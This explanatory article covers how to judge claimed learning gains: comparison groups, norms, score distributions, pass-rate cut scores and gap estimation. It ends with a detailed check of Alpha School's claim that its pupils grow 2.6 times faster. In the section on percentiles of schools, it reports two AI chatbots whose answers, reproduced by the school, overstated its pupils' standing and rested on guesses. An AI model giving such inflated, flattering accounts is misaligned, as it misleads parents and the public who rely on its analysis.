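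The two schools in the example of Lord's paradox started 10 points apart, which is 0.67 of the 15-point standard deviation and far over the limit. For studies that pass, the rules keep the disagreement between the two methods small. If scores are equally spread out on both tests, a gap of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.60 allow the methods to differ by at most 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10 standard deviations. That difference is tolerable for a programme with an effect of 0.5, but too large for one with an effect of about 0.04 per term, like the software in the Tennessee trial.

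Jean Stockard (2013), in *Throwing the Baby Out With the Bathwater?*, criticised an earlier version of these limits as too strict and calculated how often groups would exceed them by chance. With 50 pupils in each group, the difference between the means of two random samples has a standard deviation of √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2. About 21 percent of such pairs would start more than 0.25 apart, and the risk rises when a study has several starting measures. A small study can therefore fail by chance, but a reviewer who sees a large gap between two existing groups can't tell whether chance produced it.

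The limits are too lenient in another respect, because groups with equal starting scores can still differ in other ways. The pupils who scored 100 in schools averaging 90 and 110 would meet the limits with a difference of zero, but their scores would then drift 4 points apart without any programme. Matched volunteers can still differ from other pupils in motivation, as the coached SAT students did. The *Handbook* allows for this by rating studies without random assignment no higher than "Meets WWC Standards With Reservations". Researchers can avoid the problem with volunteers by recruiting them first and then choosing at random who gets the programme.

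Two simple kinds of comparison cannot isolate a programme's effect, whatever the starting scores. If one school uses the programme and one other school does not, any other difference between the schools could also explain a gap in their results. Comparing this year's pupils with last year's has a similar flaw, since staff, policies or tests may have changed.

The future of these reviews is uncertain. Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the programmes, that the US government had cancelled contracts including the Clearinghouse's. A report from the Institute of Education Sciences (2026), the agency responsible for the Clearinghouse, recommended that it stop reviewing individual studies and concentrate on guides for teachers. Anyone who wants to check a comparison can still use the thresholds.

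### Norms as a substitute for a comparison group

Many schools have no comparison group and use norms instead. The American government once included this method in its evaluation of Title I, the federal programme that pays for extra help in schools with many poor children. Under its norm-referenced model, evaluators assumed that pupils would have stayed at the same national percentile without the extra help. If pupils started at the 20th percentile and finished at the 26th, evaluators credited the programme with the rise.

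This assumption fails when a school uses the first test to choose the pupils. On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 80 is at the 9th percentile. Pupils who averaged 80 when the school chose them should average 84 the next time, which is at the 14th. A programme that taught them nothing would still appear to have raised them by five percentile points. The school can avoid this by choosing pupils with a separate test or by testing them again before the lessons, because either way the baseline is not the score used to choose them.

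The assumption can also understate a programme's effect. Percentiles stay the same only for pupils who improve as fast as the norm group. If poor children in a district usually fall from the 20th percentile to the 17th over a year, a programme that keeps them at the 20th has helped them, but the model estimates its effect as zero. Test preparation, old norms and testing in the wrong week cause further errors.

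Growth percentiles are a partial solution because they allow for the starting score. Pupils chosen for scoring 80 would be predicted to reach 84, so that rise would not be counted as an effect of the programme. But growth percentiles overstate progress at a school whose pupils average 120 every year. National norms predict that pupils who score 120 will average 116 the next time, since many of them nationally were lucky the first time. In this school the good and bad luck cancel out, so the average stays at 120, which is 4 points above the prediction. The standard deviation of second scores among pupils with the same first score is 15 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 9 points, so the average pupil appears to be at about the 67th growth percentile with no help from the teaching.

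This is Lord's paradox again, with the norm group as the comparison group. Assuming that pupils would have stayed at the same percentile is equivalent to comparing gains, while growth percentiles adjust for the starting score. A school with no comparison group can at least report both estimates. If its pupils' average rose from 80 to 90, it could write: "Without the lessons, we would have expected a spring average between 80 and 84, so the lessons may have added 6 to 10 points, minus any effect of practice."

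## Report the whole distribution of scores

Half of Programme A's pupils gained about 18 points and the other half about 2, so its average gain of 10 points describes almost none of them. Suppose that two classes of ten pupils have identical autumn scores and that both gain 4 points on average:

| Pupil | Autumn, both classes | Spring, steady class | Spring, split class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 184 | 198 |
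| 2 | 184 | 187 | 202 |
| 3 | 188 | 193 | 206 |
| 4 | 192 | 196 | 190 |
| 5 | 196 | 200 | 194 |
| 6 | 200 | 205 | 198 |
| 7 | 204 | 207 | 202 |
| 8 | 208 | 212 | 206 |
| 9 | 212 | 217 | 210 |
| 10 | 216 | 219 | 214 |
| Average | 198 | 202 | 202 |

In the steady class, everyone gains between 3 and 5 points. In the split class, the three weakest pupils gain 18 points each and the other seven lose 2. A head teacher who sees only the averages would think the two classes did equally well.

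### Before-and-after curves and percentile differences

A cumulative distribution curve shows what share of pupils score below each point on the scale. For a class of ten, the scores run along the horizontal axis and the curve rises by 10 percentage points at each pupil's score. If scores have risen throughout the class, the spring curve lies to the right of the autumn curve all the way up.

This is true of the steady class. In the split class, the share scoring below 195 falls from 40 to 20 percent, but the share scoring below 215 rises from 90 to 100 percent. The two curves cross a little above 205 because the class now has fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones.

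*Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs* (Holland, 2002) describes two ways to measure the distance between cumulative distribution functions (CDFs). The vertical distance at a given score is the difference in the share of pupils below that score, which equals the change in the pass rate if that score is the pass mark. The horizontal distance at a given percentage is the difference between the scores at that percentile, such as the 25th percentile in autumn and in spring.

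Percentile differences are easy to plot, with the percentile on the horizontal axis and the change in points on the vertical axis. A flat line means the whole distribution moved by the same amount. If the line stays at zero through the lower percentiles and then rises, only the upper part changed. *Risk factors for childhood obesity* uses a similar plot to show whether a risk factor is associated with higher weight in all children or only in the heaviest.

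The science scores of American eighth-graders on NAEP, the federal survey, show both patterns. The figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Average and percentile student scores on the grade 8 NAEP science assessment* (2026):

| | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Average | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 103 | 128 | 150 | 175 | 192 |
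| 2019 | 106 | 132 | 154 | 179 | 196 |
| 2024 | 101 | 126 | 150 | 176 | 194 |
| Change, 2009 to 2019 | +3 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Change, 2009 to 2024 | −2 | −2 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

Between 2009 and 2019 nearly the whole distribution shifted upwards. By 2024 the average was back at its 2009 level, but the low scores were slightly lower than in 2009 and the high scores slightly higher. The table gives no margins of error, so differences of 1 or 2 points may be due to chance. The evidence is firmer for eighth-grade maths between 2022 and 2024. The Nation's Report Card's *2024 Mathematics* reports no significant change in the average, while scores rose at the 75th and 90th percentiles and fell at the 10th and 25th.

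Two averages can also rise because of gains at opposite ends of the distribution. The Nation's Report Card's *Explore Results for the 2024 NAEP Mathematics Assessment* shows that fourth-graders' average rose 2 points from 2022, with significant gains at the 50th percentile and above but none at the 10th or 25th. On a separate NAEP test of nine-year-olds, the average rose from 234 to 238 between 2022 and 2025. The California School Boards Association's *The Nation's Report Card details long-term trends in math and reading* gives gains of 9 points at the 10th percentile, 7 at the 25th and 1 at the 90th. A policy for helping weak pupils would look like a failure on the first result and a success on the second, but the averages alone don't show this difference.

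Each percentile difference needs its own margin of error. *Emergence of perceptuomotor relationships during paleolithic stone toolmaking learning* compared learners before and after training at nine percentiles and used the bootstrap to find a 95 percent interval for each change. In a bootstrap, a computer draws many new samples at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. A school that tested the same pupils twice should draw pupils rather than single scores, so that each pupil's two scores stay together.

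### Finding out which pupils moved

Comparing two distributions does not show which individuals gained or lost points. If we rank the split class by score in each season, the lowest three scores rise by 10 points, the next two by 6 and the next two by 2, while the top three fall by 2. Scores rise at seven of the ten ranks even though seven of the ten pupils lost points. NAEP tests different children each time, so a rise of 9 points at the 10th percentile doesn't mean that any child gained 9 points.

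A scatterplot shows each pupil as a dot, with the autumn score along the bottom and the spring score up the side. A diagonal line marks where the two scores are equal. The steady class forms a narrow band just above the diagonal. The split class has three dots far above it on the left and seven just below it. A second line can mark the usual spring score for each starting score, so readers can see who grew less than usual. Dots crowded against the top edge suggest a ceiling. Because of regression to the mean, a scatterplot alone can't show that a programme helped weak pupils most.

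A movement table gives similar information in fewer numbers. It sorts pupils into score bands and counts how many went from each band to each other band. Here is one for the 98 pupils in Programme A who took both tests, with further invented data:

| Autumn band | Spring: below 180 | Spring: 180–189 | Spring: 190–199 | Spring: 200 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 30 |
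| 180–189 | 1 | 14 | 8 | 15 | 38 |
| 190–199 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 23 |
| 200 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 22 | 28 | 35 | 98 |

Of the 98 pupils, 54 moved up at least one band, 42 stayed in the same band and 2 fell. The first row shows that 12 of the 30 weakest pupils were still below 180 in spring, while 11 had moved up two bands. The totals show only that the lowest band shrank from 30 pupils to 13.

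Lindman (1968), in *Net-shift analysis*, proposed describing the difference between two distributions by the percentage of scores that would have to move to a neighbouring band to make them the same. This method doesn't need matched records, but it shows only net movement. If 50 of 100 pupils pass in each season, the same 50 may have passed both times, or 20 may have newly passed while 20 others newly failed. Likewise, two versions of an AI model with equal scores may have answered different questions correctly.

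Some school rating systems assign points to each cell of a movement table and average them. A handout from the IDEA Data Center (2017) lists this "value table" among the common growth models. The average depends on how many points officials give each move, so reports should also include the number of pupils in each cell. Bands also discard information about how much a score changed. With a cutoff at 180, a pupil who goes from 179 to 180 moves up a band, while one who goes from 180 to 189 stays in the same one.

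### Pass rates depend on the pass mark

A pass rate reduces the whole distribution to the share of pupils above one cut score. Ho (2008), in *The Problem With "Proficiency"*, criticised American education policy for relying on such rates, because the size of a change depends on where the cut falls. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone gains d standard deviations, the pass rate rises by

Φ(c) − Φ(c − d)

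where c is the distance of the cut above the original average, in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. For a uniform gain of 0.2 standard deviations:

| Position of the cut | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 97.7% | 98.6% | 0.9 |
| 1 below | 84.1% | 88.5% | 4.4 |
| At the average | 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 |
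| 1 above | 15.9% | 21.2% | 5.3 |
| 2 above | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

Every pupil improved by the same amount in all five cases. The share of pupils above the cut rose six times as much with the cut in the middle as with the cut 2 standard deviations higher, because many more pupils were close enough to the middle to cross it.

When gains are uneven, the choice of cut score can change the size and even the direction of the result. With a cut score of 195, the pass rate rises by 20 percentage points in the split class and by 10 in the steady class. At 210, it doesn't change in the split class and rises by 10 points in the steady class. At 215, it falls by 10 points in the split class. In *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, Ho (2007) found that Connecticut's fourth-grade reading results fell by 1 to 5 percentage points between 2003 and 2005, depending on which of NAEP's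 three cut scores he used.

Gaps in pass rates between groups are even less stable. Suppose one group averages 1 standard deviation above another, and both gain 0.2 standard deviations. If the passing score is the lower group's original average, the gap in pass rates narrows from 34 to 31 percentage points. If it is the higher group's original average, the gap widens from 34 to 37. Even if the lower group gained 0.25, and so came closer in actual scores, the gap at that higher passing score would still widen slightly, to 35. Holland used a model of small shifts like this one and real NAEP data to show that vertical distances (differences in pass rates) and horizontal distances (differences in scores) can easily lead to such contradictory conclusions. He recommended printing fuller displays of the data alongside any measure of a changing gap.

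*Testing Experts Develop New Method of Presenting Achievement-Gap Data* (Olson, 2002) describes one of these displays for fourth-grade maths in an American state. Between 1996 and 2000, the share of pupils below NAEP's "basic" level fell from more than half to about 40 percent among those eligible for free lunches, and from about 23 to 15 percent among the others. The curves also showed that the gap at the 30th percentile had shrunk from 26 points to 20. Both groups had improved and the gap had narrowed at most percentiles, so the conclusion did not depend on which cut score was used.

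Analysts can partly correct pass rates by converting them back into standard deviations. A rise from 50.0 to 57.9 percent and a rise from 2.3 to 3.6 percent both convert to 0.2 standard deviations. But the conversion assumes that scores follow bell curves with equal spread. When Ho tried a similar conversion on real trends in NAEP gaps, the "basic" and "proficient" cuts still produced very different results. The conversion also can't make pass rates comparable across states such as Texas and Arizona, because each state sets its own test and pass mark.

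### Probability-probability plots

Stretching part of a score scale changes average gains and percentile differences but not the order of the scores. A probability-probability plot uses only this order. For each possible score, it plots the share of spring pupils below that score on the horizontal axis and the share of autumn pupils below it on the vertical axis.

Ho gives the example of a state whose pass rate rises from 55 to 60 percent. The share of pupils below the pass mark falls from 45 to 40 percent, which gives the point (0.40, 0.45), with the later share first. If the distribution of scores had not changed, every point would lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means that a smaller share of pupils now falls below the score it represents.

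The area under the curve equals the probability P that a randomly chosen spring score is higher than a randomly chosen autumn score, counting ties as half. A value of 50 percent means no overall change. Ho also uses a version that reads like a standardized effect:

V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a position on the bell curve. A uniform gain of 0.2 standard deviations on a bell curve gives a P of about 56 percent and a V of 0.2.

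In both invented classes, P is 60 percent and V is about 0.36. The steady class's plot stays above the diagonal while the split class's plot dips below it near the top, but P and V don't show this difference, and neither did the average. V is mainly useful for comparing tests with different scales. Ho used it to compare state tests with NAEP and found that scores on the state tests had risen significantly more.

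### Recovering a gap from banded results

Many American states publish only the percentage of pupils in each of a few bands, such as "basic" and "proficient". *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories* (Ho and Reardon, 2012) shows how to estimate the gap between two groups from these percentages. Each cut between bands gives one point on a probability-probability plot, and the analyst has to infer the rest of the curve. Connecting the points with straight lines is simple but can underestimate the gap by almost 10 percent.

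A better method assumes that some rescaling of the test would turn both groups' scores into bell curves. The analyst converts each share into a position on the bell curve, as in this invented example:

| | First cut | Second cut | Third cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer pupils scoring below | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Poorer pupils scoring below | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Richer pupils' position | −0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
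| Poorer pupils' position | −0.25 | 0.52 | 1.28 |

The next step is to fit a straight line that predicts the poorer pupils' positions from the richer pupils'. Its slope m, here 0.91, is the ratio of the richer group's spread to the poorer group's. Its intercept a, here 0.52, is the gap between their averages in units of the poorer group's standard deviation. The estimated gap is

V = a / √((m² + 1) / 2)

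or about 0.54 standard deviations. In practice, Ho and Reardon give more weight to the points that the data locate more precisely.

They tested this and four other methods on 490 gaps between White and Black pupils in NAEP, where they knew the full distributions. With cuts placed roughly where NAEP has them, the best methods had a typical error of under 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a median gap of about 0.75. This is surprisingly accurate for three cuts, but the method recovers only the gap between two groups and can't show which pupils moved.

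Ho and Reardon advise caution in using it to measure a group's change over time. Yearly changes are much smaller than gaps between groups, so the same error matters more, and any mistake in linking one year's test to the next adds to that error. To follow a gap over time, they recommend estimating it separately in each year and then subtracting.

Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) have since used related methods to estimate trends. In *Two Watches*, they turned counts of pupils in each band into state averages and compared changes in those averages with changes in NAEP's. Between 2009 and 2024, scores rose faster on state tests than on NAEP, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. They could estimate only 750 state trends, about half of those possible, partly because states often changed their tests. They could not use states that published only a single pass rate, because one cut cannot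 show whether the spread of scores has changed.

### Small groups, privacy and readers' time

Percentiles are less precise than averages, especially near the ends of the distribution. For 98 pupils whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the average is about 1.0 points and that of the 10th percentile is about 1.7. In a class of ten, the 10th percentile depends on the scores of one or two children. A small school can report the quartiles and leave out more extreme percentiles, or combine several years' results if the test and the programme stayed the same.

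Detailed results can also identify children. Programme A's movement table has two cells containing one pupil each, so a parent who knows a child's autumn score might work out that child's spring band. In a scatterplot, the whole class may recognise a pupil from an unusual dot. Reports usually protect pupils by hiding results for small groups. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Average scores of students in grades 4, 8, and 12* (2026) prints an "s" instead of the twelfth-grade maths score of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander pupils, citing confidentiality, reliability or both.

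If a table gives the total, readers can recover a single hidden cell by subtracting the other cells from it. Programme A could instead merge cells, reporting that 54 pupils moved up and 44 stayed in the same band or fell. It could also replace the scatterplot's dots with shaded squares, each covering at least ten pupils.

Most parents will not study five plots. Percentile differences and a short movement table are enough for a public report, and the other plots can go in an appendix. NAEP's public results already give five percentiles alongside the average.

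### A minimum report

The table below is a minimum report for Programme A, with some further invented figures. The results are for the 98 pupils who took both tests.

| What to report | Programme A |
|---|---|
| Test | The same national maths test in autumn and spring, with the same time limit and marking |
| How pupils entered | Families volunteered; nobody selected pupils by score |
| Eligible, enrolled, tested in autumn, tested in spring, analysed | 160, 104, 100, 98, 98 |
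| Average score (standard deviation) | Autumn 185 (10), spring 195 (13) |
| Starting level | 185 is at the 16th percentile of pupils on current national norms |
| Average gain | 10 points (95 percent interval 8.4 to 11.6), or 0.67 of the national standard deviation |
| Usual gain from the same starting score | 6 points |
| Comparison group | None, so the effect of the tutoring is unknown |
| Autumn scores at the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles | 172, 178, 185, 192, 198 |
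| Spring scores at the same percentiles | 178, 186, 195, 204, 212 |
| Changes at those percentiles | +6, +8, +10, +12, +14 |
| Individual gains | Half near 18 points, half near 2 |
| Pupils who gained less than the usual 6 points | 49 of 98 |
| Movement between 10-point bands | 54 moved up; 44 stayed or fell |
| Other subjects tested | Reading: average gain 4 points, usual gain 5 |

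## A worked check of one published claim: Alpha School's growth multiples

Alpha School is a chain of American private schools where pupils spend about two hours each morning learning core subjects from software. Adults called guides motivate the pupils but mostly do not teach. MacKenzie Price co-founded the first campus in Austin, Texas, in 2014, and a company called 2 Hour Learning markets the method. Most campuses charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year. Wexler's *My Visit to Alpha School* puts the number of campuses at 42.

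Alpha School's website claims that its pupils on average "grow 2.6 times faster than peers" on MAP Growth. The school deserves credit for publishing enough figures for outsiders to check the claim, since elite private schools rarely publish such results for younger pupils.

### How 2 became 2.6

The multiples appear in a white paper, 2 Hour Learning's *Transforming Classrooms & Unlocking Potential with AI-Powered Mastery Learning*:

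| Group | Multiple of usual growth |
|---|---|
| All pupils | at least 2 |
| "Top 2/3rds" | 2.6 |
| Top 20 percent | nearly 4 |
| Seven boys who were two years behind | 4.6 |
| Campus in Brownsville, Texas | 2.1 |

Here 2.6 is the figure for the top two-thirds, and the figure for everyone is 2. The website gives 2.6 as the average for all pupils, and another Alpha School page lists it as "Average MAP Growth". It seems likely that somebody dropped the words "top two-thirds", though Alpha may have calculated a new average from another year's tests and happened to get the same number.

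Leaving out a third of the pupils matters a great deal. If all pupils average exactly 2 and the top two-thirds average 2.6, the remaining third average (2 − ⅔ × 2.6) / ⅓, or 0.8, which means they grew more slowly than usual. This calculation assumes that every pupil's multiple counts equally. Because the white paper gives the overall average as "at least 2", the remaining third's average could be somewhat higher.

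The text doesn't define "top". The figures appear under a heading about achievement, which suggests that the company ranked pupils by their scores. If it ranked them by growth, the multiples would be high at any school. American fifth-graders usually gain 9.61 points in maths from autumn to spring, with a standard deviation of 6.53. If gains follow a bell curve, the fastest-growing two-thirds gain 1.4 times the usual amount and the fastest-growing fifth gain 2.0 times. In eighth grade, where usual growth is smaller, the multiples are 1.7 and 2.8. The chart's caption also describes the two-thirds group differently, as the "middle 2/3rd".

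The seven boys are even weaker evidence. They were picked from a larger school and had started far behind, so regression to the mean probably raised their later scores. The multiple for the gifted school in Alpha's network also rests on very few pupils. An Alpha parent's review on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2025) puts it at about 5, based on only five pupils who took both the autumn and winter tests. The parent did not expect it to last, and by the end of the year it was about 4, according to *The science behind Alpha's amazing results* in Austin Scholar, a newsletter by a former Alpha pupil.

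### The fifth-grader who gains 4 points

As an example of learning at double speed, the white paper says a median fifth-grader usually gains 4 points in maths over a year and would gain 8 at Alpha. But in the 2020 norms, which the white paper cites, the usual fifth-grade gain is 9.61 points from autumn to spring, so a pupil who gained 8 points over that period would be growing more slowly than usual.

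The podcast The AI Who Taught Me argues that the company read the wrong column of the norms. The company may have used the gain from winter to spring, 4.05 points, or the difference between the spring averages of fifth-graders (218.75) and sixth-graders (222.88), 4.13 points. The second explanation fits better because comparing spring scores in adjacent grades also reproduces the white paper's other example, a seventh-grader at the 99th percentile who usually gains 7 points. The 99th percentile in spring is about 270 in seventh grade and 277 in eighth. The parent on Astral Codex Ten reads the same chart this way.

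A gain measured from one spring to the next includes the summer, when scores fall. The average NWEA score drops from 218.75 at the end of fifth grade to 214.75 at the start of sixth, then rises 8.13 points by spring, for a net gain of 4.13. Only gains that are also measured from spring to spring can be fairly compared with that figure. If a school divides its autumn-to-spring gains by 4.13, a sixth-grader who makes the average gain of 8.13 points will appear to learn about twice as fast as average.

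The white paper doesn't make clear whether Alpha made this mistake in its own multiples. 2 Hour Learning's results page attributes them to "MAP Spring '23 and Fall '24" tests. If those were the first and last tests, the period contained two summers and one school year. Average scores rise by about 1.5 points over such a period, for example from 218.75 for fifth-graders in spring to 220.21 for seventh-graders in autumn. Dividing by so small a number would produce very large multiples, so the label may simply be a careless mistake.

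### The multiples recalculated

A later document, Alpha School's *Student Growth Summary Report* (2025), allows a direct calculation. It gives results by grade for autumn 2024 to spring 2025, in the format NWEA provides to schools. The projected gain is the gain NWEA expects of a grade with the same starting average and the same number of weeks between tests.

| Grade | Pupils tested in maths | Maths gain | Projected | Multiple | Reading gain | Projected | Multiple |
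|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 14 | 32.0 | 14.7 | 2.2 | 28.2 | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 23 | 33.3 | 16.3 | 2.0 | 26.3 | 17.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 21.2 | 14.9 | 1.4 | 18.1 | 14.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 18 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 1.4 | 14.2 | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 17 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 1.4 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 15.3 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 18 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 14 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
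| 8 | 20 | 12.1 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Total points, all pupils | 148 | 2,901 | 1,715 | 1.7 | 2,201 | 1,421 | 1.5 |

The last row weights each grade's average by its number of pupils. The same calculation gives about 1.7 for language usage and 1.9 for science, which fewer pupils took. The standard errors that NWEA prints give a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.6 to 1.8 for maths and 1.4 to 1.7 for reading. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between these results and a multiple of 2, let alone 2.6.

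The growth is still impressive. The average pupil gained 8 points more than projected in maths and 5 more in reading, or about 1.2 and 0.7 standard deviations of individual gains. According to Live in the Future's *AI-powered private school (Austin, TX) claiming 2-hour academics*, Peter Naimoli, an Alpha parent, proposed using standard deviations, but the school's leaders refused. He thinks Alpha pupils probably do learn faster in some subjects, but calls the 2x and 2.6x figures marketing fiction.

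Kindergarten and first grade had 37 of the 148 pupils but accounted for just over half of the extra maths points. Without them, the maths multiple falls to 1.5. According to Austin Scholar, adults do some of the teaching in the youngest classes, although the software still delivers more than 80 percent of lessons. The youngest pupils' results are therefore the least suitable evidence for a school without teachers.

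The maths multiples also depend on which norms are used. Alpha's sixth-graders started at an average of 231.2 and gained 12.4 points, which is 1.4 times the projection under the 2020 norms that Alpha's document uses. Under the 2025 norms, pupils with that starting score usually gain about 10.9 points, so the multiple would be 1.1. That would understate the pupils' growth if they took the older version of the test, on which maths gains tend to be smaller. Whoever publishes the figures should say which version the pupils took.

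Multiples close to 2.6 reappear in Alpha's results from autumn 2025 to winter 2026. The teacher who writes fivetwelvethirteen averaged the multiples for each grade and got about 2.5 in maths and 2.8 in reading. He warned that these averages were probably too high, because the largest multiples were in the highest grades, which have fewer pupils. Alpha School's *Alpha’s Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here’s What the Data Actually Says* reports, for example, that grade 11 pupils gained 10 points in maths against a usual gain of 2, a multiple of 5. If that usual gain was rounded to the nearest whole number, the true multiple could be from about 4 to nearly 7. In reading, the usual gain in grades 10 and 11 was zero or negative, so no sensible multiple exists.

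### Who is missing

The 2024–25 results cover only pupils who took both tests. They don't show how many pupils enrolled, how many left during the year, or how many arrived too late for the autumn test. The white paper says the method works for 80 to 90 percent of children, so some of the others may leave before spring. According to CBS News' *This teacherless school says AI can teach students in 2 hours*, the school says it asks pupils to leave only for behaviour, but families can also withdraw a struggling child.

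As a pessimistic case, suppose that 15 percent of the students who started the year left before the spring test. If they would have made the usual gain, the maths multiple for all of the students would be 1.6 instead of 1.7. If they would have gained nothing, it would be about 1.4. Attrition on this scale could exaggerate the growth but not account for all of it.

### How many pupils double their growth

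An average multiple doesn't show how many pupils reach it. Alpha's target for its pupils is twice the usual growth. According to Wexler, a New York Times analysis found that fewer than half of them met this target in both maths and reading between autumn 2025 and early 2026. A spokesperson told her that "2x" describes the average and not every pupil in every subject. Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*, reports from internal data that 42 percent met the target in both subjects, and that half of the pupils up to grade 8 missed it in maths.

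The spokesperson's reply is arithmetically correct, since a few very fast learners can pull an average up to 2. It is less helpful to a parent who wants to know how one child will probably do. But the target is hard to reach. On the 2020 autumn-to-winter norms, about 2 percent of kindergartners, 14 percent of fifth-graders and 27 percent of eighth-graders at an ordinary school would double the usual maths gain. These shares are all well below half.

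For 2024–25 Alpha published two better measures of the spread, which are more informative to parents than any multiple. In each subject, 84 percent of pupils met their individual growth projections (124 of 148 in maths and 127 of 151 in reading). The median pupil's growth percentile in maths ranged from the 67th in sixth grade to the 99th in the two youngest grades, and in reading from the 64th in eighth grade to the 98th in kindergarten.

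### The 99th percentile of schools

Alpha also advertises that its pupils score in the top 1 percent nationally. In autumn 2024, seven of its nine grades were already at the 99th percentile in maths, and eight were in reading. These are percentiles of schools, and the same averages rank much lower among individual pupils. The eighth-graders averaged 246.1 in maths that autumn, which is (246.1 − 224.92) / 18.94 = 1.12 standard deviations above the national average for pupils, or near the 87th percentile. By spring they had reached about the 92nd.

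2 Hour Learning's results page words this correctly, saying that its "classes" score in the top 1 to 2 percent. Alpha's mid-year article gets it wrong. Joe Liemandt, the school's principal, gave the results to two AI chatbots, and the article reproduces their answers. One concluded that Alpha's average pupil outscores 99 percent of individual pupils in virtually every grade. But the article puts the fifth-graders' winter maths average of 229.6 at the 98th percentile, when it is only about the 83rd percentile of pupils on the 2020 norms. The chatbots also compared Alpha with famous private schools. Most of those schools publish no MAP results, so the comparisons rest on projected SAT scores and guesses about typical percentiles.

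Kindergarten scores are a better test of whether Alpha selects strong pupils than the high autumn scores in the upper grades, because some older pupils had been at the school for years and may have learned the material there. Alpha's kindergartners averaged 158.5 in maths in the first week of the school year, which is about the 94th percentile for American kindergartners. A few may have attended Alpha's pre-kindergarten class, but most of this lead must have come from home or from other preschools.

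### Growth from the same starting score

Alpha's defenders have a good answer to the objection that the school merely attracts clever children. In a comment on fivetwelvethirteen's article, an Alpha parent described a daughter whose autumn maths score of 213 put her at the 97th percentile. Children with that score usually gain 7 points by winter, and she gained 17. The parent argued that selection could explain her high starting score, but not why she improved more than twice as fast as others with the same starting score.

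This argument rules out the simplest form of selection. The projections already allow for the starting score, and high scorers don't automatically beat them. Regression to the mean does raise growth percentiles somewhat at a school with high scores. In the earlier invented example, it put the average pupil at the 67th percentile. MAP scores are more stable than the scores in that example, with a correlation of about 0.9 between autumn and spring in sixth-grade maths. Repeating the calculation with that correlation gives about the 62nd percentile. This effect could explain most of Alpha's result in eighth-grade reading, but not medians in the 80s and 90s.

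Families may still choose the school for reasons that affect growth directly, as they did with SAT coaching, and Alpha also selects the pupils it admits. The school told CBS News that it does not screen applicants on grades or test scores, but wants children who are coachable and self-motivated. Meyer's *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?* lists further conditions from the school's application pages and its founders' interviews. Applicants spend at least one trial day at the school, or up to five hours for kindergartners. They must not have been suspended or expelled elsewhere, and Price has said that the pupil, not only the parents, must want to come. The white paper attributes 90 percent of the method's success to motivated pupils.

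If motivation matters that much, a school that admits motivated children should see fast growth even with ordinary teaching. Comparing its pupils with national norms can't separate this from the effect of the school. Andrew McEachin, who helped to develop the MAP tests, says in Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* that strong results may reflect who attends the school, and that MAP reports aren't designed to show why scores are high. Alpha pupils also practise test-taking techniques in their morning lessons, which could raise their scores more than it improves their knowledge.

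Two informal comparisons help a little. According to the review on Astral Codex Ten, children in a home-school pilot used the same software without the guides and rewards, and their scores grew at about the usual rate. Parents who volunteer for such a pilot are presumably keen too, so keen parents and the software don't seem to be enough to produce faster growth. The second comparison is with a free public school in Colorado, where the teacher who writes fivetwelvethirteen teaches maths in ordinary whole-class lessons. His pupils' scores recently grew 1.5 times as fast as usual on the same test. That was his best result there, so it is weak evidence about a typical class, but it is close to Alpha's own figures for grades 2 to 8.

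Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, argues that Alpha's growth is real even though its growth scores are not. The 2024–25 figures fit that view, but they don't show how much of that growth the same children would have made at another good school.

### Unbound Academy

Schools that can't choose their pupils should give a better idea of what the method can do for other children. Unbound Academy is a free online charter school in Arizona, which means that it is publicly funded but privately run. It opened in autumn 2025 with Price as president of its board and the 2 Hour Learning method, and it has to admit pupils whether or not they seem coachable. Meyer found its first-year results in a slideshow for the board:

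| Share of pupils proficient | Assumed at the start | Target for the first year | Result | Arizona average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 34% | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| English | 40% | 65% | 28% | 42% |

These results show that the school's forecast was badly wrong, but not how much its pupils learned. The first column is an assumption the founders made in their charter application, before they had any pupils. They set the targets about halfway between that assumption and an eventual goal of 90 percent. Nobody has published how the pupils scored when they arrived. Meyer acknowledges that they may have started far below the assumed level, as pupils who move to a new online school might. If they did, 10 percent could be an improvement.

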